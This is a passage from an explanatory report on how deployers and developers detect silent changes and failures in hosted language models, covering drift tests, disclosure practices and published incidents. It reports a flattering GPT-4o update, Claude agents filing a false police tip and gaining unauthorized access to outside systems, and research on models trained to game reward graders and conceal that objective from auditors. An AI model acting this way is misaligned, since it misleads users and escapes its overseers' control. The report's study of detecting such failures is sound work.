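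The surrounding system includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. It also includes filters that block certain inputs or outputs, search tools that supply documents, limits on how long the model may reason, and routing, which decides which server or version handles each request. Changing any of these can alter the model's answers without changing its weights. In 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

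One model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. If such a filter blocked descriptions of violence, a scribe running on Azure might omit a patient's account of an assault that the same model would have recorded elsewhere. The host Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same weights, does not.

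### Snapshots, aliases and published evaluations

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the developer can reassign to new versions. A company that wants stability can "pin" a snapshot by requesting it by its exact name. If the company uses an alias, its model changes whenever the developer reassigns that alias.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek described these in its release notes, so a careful customer could have known. But a hospital whose AI scribe used deepseek-chat would have changed models repeatedly without anyone at the hospital or the scribe's maker deciding to.

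To find out how much developers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine of them on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. They also scored seven hosts.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they tested for safety | 1 |
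| Let an outsider link the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

Most of these developers publish a lot about safety, but customers can't tell which model version the results describe. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't identify which one produced the scores.

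Anthropic is the partial exception because it names the snapshot it tested, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Even then, a customer has to take the developer's word that the API is serving that snapshot with the system prompt and filters used in testing.

It is technically possible to identify model versions more precisely. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files change. An evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later, though she still has to trust Replicate to report the hash correctly.

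The developer's announcements may not apply to a model on another company's cloud. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An integrator that rented the model through AWS and followed only Anthropic's notices would have had the wrong retirement date. None of the seven developers that run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, so an employee who tries a model there before her company rents it may be testing a different version.

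One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the developers independently, so another rater might have judged some borderline cases differently. The scores also cover only what outsiders can verify. A large customer may get better information under its contract, and a developer may keep excellent internal records that it doesn't publish.

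### Terms that discourage testing

Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Only Cohere's restrict it explicitly, by banning use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their models for competing products, which could plausibly extend to comparing the models with a rival's. Cohere also earned a larger share of the points available to it than any other developer in the study, so a company can disclose a lot and still limit outside testing.

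Developers enforce clauses against using their models to build competing products. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

A hospital that tests the AI scribe it uses is unlikely to count as a competitor. An integrator that also trains its own models, as Abridge does, has more reason to worry. So does anyone who wants to publish comparisons for a pool of hospitals, which is why Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for good-faith testing.

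### The first evidence of drift

Few developers say exactly what has changed in a model, so researchers have tried to detect changes from its answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew public attention to the problem by comparing how OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version ignored an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on this task over the same period.

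Those figures come from a revised version of the paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. In the first version every number was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with composites and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". This suggests that the model's default answer had changed without any change in its ability to identify primes.

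The two tests used different composite numbers, which probably explains why the March version still looks much better in the revised paper. The critics avoided numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about half were even and easy to recognize as composite.

The critique also objected to how the paper's first version judged code. The researchers checked only whether an answer would run exactly as written, and the June version had started adding text around its code, so a correct program could count as a failure. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

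This distinction matters less to a company that relies on the model than to researchers. Software that expects bare code will break when the model adds an introduction, even if the code is correct. Chen and colleagues compared two named snapshots, so a company pinned to the March version would have avoided the change until OpenAI retired that version.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a change is hard to spot by reading them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether answers from a trusted reference and answers from the service being checked could have come from the same model. The reference can be a copy of the model on the deployer's own computers or the service itself at an earlier date.

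The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. The one that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If each word is one token, "patient is allergic to penicillin" and "patient is allergic to aspirin" match in four positions out of five.

The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the two sets are:

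MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the service, k is the kernel, and E means the average over many such pairs. The test compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, and so do two service answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also match in 20 on average, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match in only 17, it is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6, which suggests the two sets come from different models.

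Chance alone can produce an MMD above zero, so the researchers need to know how large a value to expect when nothing has changed. One method is a permutation test, in which they pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If eight of those splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.008, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

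Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. They quantized some models and watermarked others, adding hidden statistical patterns that identify text as AI-written. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power was 77.4%, meaning that it typically detected a real alteration about three times in four. It was much worse at telling full precision from fp16, a slightly lower precision, but hosts commonly use fp16 and few customers would object to it.

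The researchers then checked 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They counted a service as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the fp16 versions, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

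These results don't show that the 11 services were worse, and the hosts may have changed them since. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. He did the work at Stanford, and the team says it didn't share the results with any host before publication. The code and a million sample answers are public, so others can check the method.

### Where the comparison fails

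*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to detect a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Models often gave their family name correctly, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make many of them identify themselves as a different company's model.

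Another method is to train a classifier to tell two models' writing apart. This can work well for models from different companies. But when Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from their quantized versions this way, the classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The MMD test also did worse than in the earlier study. On smaller quantized models, its power stayed below 20%. It could detect a quantized version of a larger model, but when the host substituted that version for only a fifth of the answers, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance. This is a serious weakness for detecting routing faults, which may affect only some requests. For example, a 2025 fault at Anthropic affected, at its peak, 16% of requests to one Claude model.

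Conversely, differences in software can make an honest host look dishonest. Cai and colleagues compared answers from several services with answers from their own copies of two models, using settings that should have removed randomness. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. A company that treated every difference as evidence of substitution would wrongly accuse many hosts.

Log probabilities give a stronger signal. Before a language model chooses each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These can show that a token's probability fell from 80% to 74%, whereas text shows only which token the model chose. Cai and colleagues found that comparing log probabilities was the best software method, but in March 2025 OpenAI returned them and Anthropic, Mistral and AWS did not. To verify which model a host is serving,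 an auditor also needs log probabilities from her own copy of the claimed model. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that requires a local copy. It checks where the service's tokens rank among those the local copy would choose.

Some chips can offer firmer proof by running a model in a sealed area and certifying which software and weights they loaded. In one trial by Cai and colleagues, this slowed total output by about 3% when the computer was handling 64 requests at once. A customer can't set this up alone because the host has to offer it.

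### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

A fault can appear on any day, so a deployer has to keep testing, and the cost of even a one-dollar audit adds up. At the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1, running the MMD test every hour would cost $146 a year for each model, while the log-probability test designed by Chauvin and colleagues would cost 14 cents.

The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token with its log probabilities. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process different users' requests together and may use different chips. The researchers therefore average them over many responses and compare the averages from two periods, again using a permutation test. They don't need a copy of the model, because they compare the service with its own past responses. One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights.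 In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of further training.

Many services don't return log probabilities, however. Of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, only 23% did. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one host.) For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) devised a test that needs only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They set the randomness of the model's choices to its minimum and look for "border inputs", short prompts for which two first tokens are so nearly tied that a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie.

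Suppose a model begins its answer to a prompt with "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half. If the model hasn't changed, three tries will all give the same word a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is only weak evidence of a change. With five such prompts, the chance that every one gives the same word three times is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. If that happens, the model has probably changed.

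The table compares the costs. AUROC here measures how well a test separates altered models from unaltered ones, whereas for the sepsis model it measured how well the model ranked patients. The two studies used different sets of models, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Test | Models in the study | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 5 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
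| Algebra questions with known answers | 5 | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD, original version | 5 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Border inputs | 9 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| MMD with randomness at its minimum | 9 | 0.88 | $67 |

Hourly testing requires a strict threshold. A test with a 1% false alarm rate, run 8,760 times a year, would raise about 88 false alarms per model. In live monitoring, the log-probability team reported a change only when the difference was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold makes false alarms rare but could miss small changes.

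The team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers found two changes across Azure's four endpoints and none across OpenAI's 19. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

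Without confirmation from the companies, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real. The border-input study, which has somewhat better evidence, checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Most of the endpoints served inexpensive models, so the rate may not hold for the models that hospitals and banks rent.

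The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints because the API hides the reasoning that the model produces before its answer, including the first token, which the test needs. A company that deploys a model with hidden reasoning would need a different method.

### What a detected change means

A hospital cannot use any of these tests to find out whether its notes have become worse. The tests are good at detecting changes because they are sensitive, so they also detect harmless ones. At one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change that was probably only in how the host converted tokens into text.

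The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39) between the MMD for pairs of services and the gap in their accuracy on programming tasks. Their kernel compares texts position by position and doesn't measure meaning. "Patient is allergic to penicillin" and "patient not allergic to penicillin" match in four positions out of five. Adding "the" to the start of a sentence shifts every later word and can remove almost all the matches without changing the meaning.

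Cai and colleagues found that a quantized version of a large Llama model scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. A customer who paid for the original but received the quantized version might never notice a difference in the answers, though they might fairly complain about the substitution.

A test based on the letter "x" can also miss important changes. If a host adds a filter that removes drug doses, every discharge summary may lose its doses even though the reply to "x" will stay the same.

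The tests also depend on the reference. A company that uses a service's past answers as the reference can learn whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it originally ran the advertised model. To check that, the company needs a trusted copy of the model, and only the developer or an authorized host can supply one for a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Most newer methods still need a reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), on services that resell access to models, first builds a reference fingerprint of each claimed model. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools instead of its wording, but still compares the suspect service with a reference. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), on auditing how much a model reasons, may be an exception because it describes its method as "reference-free".

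These tests involve sending the letter "x" directly to a language model, which most hospitals can't do with the model inside an AI scribe. The company that integrates the model into the scribe can run the tests for a few dollars a year, but the hospital depends on that company to report the results.

### A fixed set of the deployer's own cases

A deployer has to test the model on its own work to know whether a change matters. It can rerun a fixed test set, like the bank's, whenever it learns or suspects that something has changed. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, show why it should look beyond the average score. They tested five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation on recognizing abusive comments, and treated each move from an older model to a newer one as an update.

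Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. Even when it rose, the new model almost always got at least one comment wrong that the old one had got right. In one set of online discussions, 90% of the new mistakes were on abusive posts, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have missed that its filter was letting more abuse through. These models are long out of date, but the same could happen with any update that improves some answers and worsens others.

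The best prompt also changed. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt but raised it by 4.1 points with a prompt that included examples. A deployer whose score falls should therefore try rewriting the prompt before rejecting the new model.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The deployer lists what the model must do and sets a threshold for each requirement. It groups its test cases by the kind of harm an error could cause and scores each group separately. If a new version misses any threshold, the deployer doesn't adopt it until someone has reviewed the failure. A hospital using an AI scribe might require every allergy to appear in the note but accept the occasional omission of a remark about a patient's holiday.

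They tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Results stayed fairly stable on tasks involving databases and logins but often broke on tasks that required a strict data format. One model's code passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent update. It might also have been ordinary variation, since other answers passed in one run and failed in another. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

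A simple measure of drift is the share of cases for which the outcome differs between two versions. *RADE* (2026) defines it for outcomes such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. A value above zero isn't necessarily bad, because some changes may be improvements, but the comparison shows the deployer which cases to read. The measure misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. It also recommends adding fresh cases, because a fixed set will gradually stop resembling real work.

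An integrator or a group of hospitals could apply this to a scribe by recording 300 consultations with actors and listing the facts that each note must contain. The lists make omissions easier to catch, because an AI checker only has to look for each fact instead of working out what is missing. The recordings involve no real patients, so the hospitals could keep them for years.

Suppose that 285 of the 300 notes contain every required fact before an update and 270 do afterwards, with 21 notes going from complete to incomplete and six going the other way. If the update made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 6 would happen only about 0.6% of the time. Comparing just the two totals, as if they came from different consultations, would give about 2%. Using the same recordings each time provides stronger evidence from the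 same amount of work. A test of this size would still almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 50,000 notes.

The hospitals should run the set twice before any update, because some notes will differ even when nothing has changed. If 5% of outcomes change between two identical runs, a 5% change after an update is no cause for concern.

A bad test result is more useful to deployers that can refuse the update. An integrator that has pinned a snapshot can test the next one and stay with the old version if it fails, at least until the developer retires it. If the scribe uses an alias, the new version may already have written patients' notes by the time anyone runs the test. The hospitals can then only complain, change the prompt if they control it, or stop using the scribe.

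A fixed set can also narrow down the cause. If omissions rise in real notes but not in the recorded consultations, the hospital should look for a local cause. If they rise in both, the cause probably lies in the product. The integrator can then send saved transcripts straight to the language model, using the same prompt as before. If the resulting notes are also worse, the model or its host has probably changed. If not, the integrator should check its speech recognition and its own recent changes.

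## Which failures developers caught and which they missed

A developer has the model's weights, its training data and its own test results, so one might expect it to find most failures before its customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of failures in their own products, including what their checks had shown beforehand and roughly when outsiders began to complain.

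### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

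OpenAI's staff watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It therefore took about three days to recognize the failure and five to remove it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints. Staff were reading user feedback that weekend, so it is hard to say whether the company or its users noticed first.

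Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

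The A/B test was probably a poor check because it measured something close to what the update had trained the model to produce. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. The A/B test also relied on users' thumbs ratings and preferences, so a more flattering model would tend to do well on it.

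Users could see this failure without inside access because the praise was so excessive. If the update had instead made ChatGPT side with the user in 55% of disagreements rather than 50%, each reply would have looked reasonable, and users would probably have noticed nothing. OpenAI could have detected that shift by testing each version on about 1,600 disagreements, but only if it had thought to test for it. A company whose employees used ChatGPT would have had little reason to run such a test, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it.

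### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and September 2025, three faults in the way Anthropic ran its Claude models made some answers worse. The table gives the details from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
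| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| An error in the software that prepares code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

Some users complained in early August, before Anthropic detected a problem, but the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the ones it normally receives. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and grew more frequent. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced that engineers had found the causes, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page.

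Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were describing. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result may still mark the answer correct. Scores also varied by chance. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users had not sent as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how it spread requests across its servers, although that change had made the first fault much worse.

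A test can miss a fault like this when it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose that Claude normally fails 5% of test questions, but fails half of those that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 5.36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, engineers would need almost 60,000 questions from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the failure rate rises to 12.2%, and about 230 questions each time would be enough. The test must also run on the servers that customers use, and Anthropic said it would start running tests there continuously.

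A single deployer would have had even more trouble detecting these faults. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On other companies' clouds, the share of requests misrouted this way peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't affect those clouds. Customers therefore gave contradictory accounts of the same model, which looked to Anthropic like random variation. Anyone who had pooled the complaints and recorded the host for each might have seen that most came from people using Anthropic's own service.

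Customers could not have found the cause, because that required access to Anthropic's systems. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed a deeper error that the workaround had been hiding. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the error could come or go when engineers switched on their debugging tools. But after Anthropic had fixed one model, customers' complaints about another, Claude Opus 3, led engineers to the same error there.

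### Who reports failures in cloud services

These cases might be exceptional, but a larger set of ordinary incidents has also been studied. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its cloud customers and keeps a database of incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analyzed those from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

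The 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite doesn't show how often customers noticed a failure before the company did, because the "people" include Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers.

It also covers many failures that have little to do with what the model writes. Among the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail, 49.8% were slow or unavailable services and 35.7% were failures to set up a model or its computers. A computer can detect most of these by timing responses and counting error messages. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter, and users often reported those. People therefore probably report well over 38.3% of bad answers.

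Microsoft's monitoring of these services was still immature. Nearly half of them were in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. The monitoring may have improved since February 2024, and other hosts may do better or worse.

Microsoft's engineers could inspect logs, settings and hardware, but they still found it difficult to identify what caused a failure. An odd answer could result from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a coding error or a customer's misuse. Incidents in generative AI services took 72% longer to resolve on average than incidents in other services, and about a fifth of the serious generative AI incidents went away without anyone fixing them. If such a fault gave a hospital bad notes on Tuesday, the hospital might find nothing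 wrong on Wednesday, and its vendor might never learn what had happened.

### Unintended actions by Claude

In 2026 Anthropic reported a different kind of failure, in which Claude models acting as agents did unintended things on real websites. On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely suggested that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

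Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic may have found the tip sooner, because the 81 days also include the time it took to report it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

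The first step of detection had worked at the police website, where a person or software had marked the tip as spam. But a false tip from a language model looks much like a false tip from a person, so the police had little chance of tracing this one to Anthropic. Anthropic, the developer, had a record of the whole test and was probably the only party that could complete the remaining steps, but it still took up to 81 days to do so.

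Anthropic disclosed the tip and several other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. The company said the cases it had found so far had minimal impact. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

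In an earlier search, Anthropic overlooked a failure recorded in its own files. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are complete records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

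The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents is a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic's staff also knew what these four looked like, and a new kind of incident might be harder to find.

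An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found another group of failures when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access on and some of the model's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October.

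Like a deployer, the institute was running a model it had not built on tasks it had chosen. It had only 43 runs to examine, but the failure was so common that even ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one case. A company that uses agents could therefore catch a frequent failure by keeping complete records of what they do and reading a few dozen, but it would seldom find a rare one this way.

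The table compares the cases for which the published dates allow an estimate of the delay.

| Failure | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | OpenAI and its users, at about the same time | About 3 days until OpenAI was sure |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Users | About 3 weeks until Anthropic began investigating |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | At most 81 days, including the time taken to notify the police |
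| Unauthorized access in January 2026 | Anthropic | About 7 months |

The delays were longest where the fewest people could see the failure. Hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery, while the January incident was in a file that only Anthropic was likely to search. Anthropic could have found it there, but nobody searched the file for months.

### Searching for a hidden objective

None of these cases shows how well developers can find behavior that looks normal in any single output, such as an AI scribe nudging doctors toward recording more diagnoses. Nobody knows how many deployed models have faults like this, but researchers can plant one in a model and see who finds it.

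In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, even where the graders were wrong. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 unusual preferences of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also exploited preferences it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

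A recipe that contains chocolate looks normal. To suspect a problem, a reader would have to notice chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong and connect this with other oddities unrelated to food.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted in it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents and wrote prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into many small patterns, some of which people can interpret.

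This result supports the view that developers are better placed to find hidden behavior, but it is limited evidence because only one of the four teams lacked inside access. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance of it being that team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

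*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader comparison, and its results are more favorable to black-box access. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only prompts and answers, particularly those that use a second model to write many varied prompts.

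Inside access may still be valuable. Some tools gave useful evidence when researchers tested them separately but did little to improve the agent's results, so the agent may have been poor at using them. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior into the model. Together, the two studies suggest that a skilled outsider can find some hidden behavior, and that inside access helps most when the investigator knows how to use it.

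Most deployers have much less access to a model than the black-box investigators had in these experiments. Those investigators could send the model any prompt, as often as they liked, and they knew there was something to find. A hospital with an AI scribe can only record more consultations and read the resulting notes, and it has no particular reason to suspect a hidden objective.

A deployer with many outputs can at least count how often particular features appear in them. Suppose that a model puts chocolate in 10% of its recipes and a comparable model does so in 5%. A deployer who already suspected that the model overused chocolate could detect the difference with about 430 recipes from each model. A deployer with no specific suspicion might have software check 10,000 features, from ingredients to sentence length, but the usual 5% significance threshold would then produce about 500 false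 alarms. A threshold strict enough to avoid nearly all of these would require about 1,600 recipes from each model, which is still feasible.

Two honest models also differ in hundreds of ways, so the software would report many real differences that didn't matter, and the hard part would be deciding which ones did. For a scribe, that means going back to patients to find out whether the extra diagnoses were correct. A developer that found billing documents in the training data could explain the extra diagnoses much faster, but it would still need the hospital to tell it whether they were wrong.

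A planted objective is an imperfect stand-in for a real failure. Researchers know it is there and can tell when somebody has found it, whereas a real investigation has no such end point. The planted objective also came with documents describing it, which made searching the training data unusually productive. A real tendency may have no single source. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, seems to have resulted from several training changes that had each looked harmless, so searching for a suspicious document would probably have found nothing. OpenAI had every kind of access that the successful teams had, but it lacked a test for flattery.

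### Failures missing from the published record

The published cases are a biased sample, because each is a failure that somebody noticed and a company then chose to describe. They also come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that publishes nothing may have better or worse monitoring, or its lawyers may just be stricter about what it discloses.

Published cases make both developers and deployers look less effective at catching failures than they are. Companies seldom write about bad updates that their tests catch before release, and customers never see those updates. If a hospital notices that its AI scribe has become worse and quietly changes vendors, the developer may never hear about the problem. Published cases also leave out failures that neither side has noticed.

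Developers sometimes acknowledge this last group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, "similar issues unknown to us". Its February 2026 risk report had not covered those platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. In April, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. These were failures of safeguards, not of a model, but they show that a company with full access to its own systems can still not know which parts to check.

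To settle who detects more failures, researchers would need a record that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to publish. For each failure, it would give the model version, the date the failure began and the share of outputs it affected. It would also give the dates when the developer, the integrator and the deployer each first had a sign of the failure, and what their tests showed at the time. It would have to include failures that developers caught before release and errors that doctors corrected before anyone was hurt. Developers' current reporting duties won't produce such a record, because they cover only serious harm and a few events that make a catastrophe more likely.

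If the developer and its customers kept separate lists, researchers could also estimate how many failures both had missed. Suppose that in one year a developer finds 60 failures in a released model and its customers find 40, with 12 on both lists. The developer found 12 of the customers' 40, so it seems to catch about 30% of failures. If its 60 are 30% of the total, there were about 200 failures. The two lists contain 88 different failures, so both missed about 112. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

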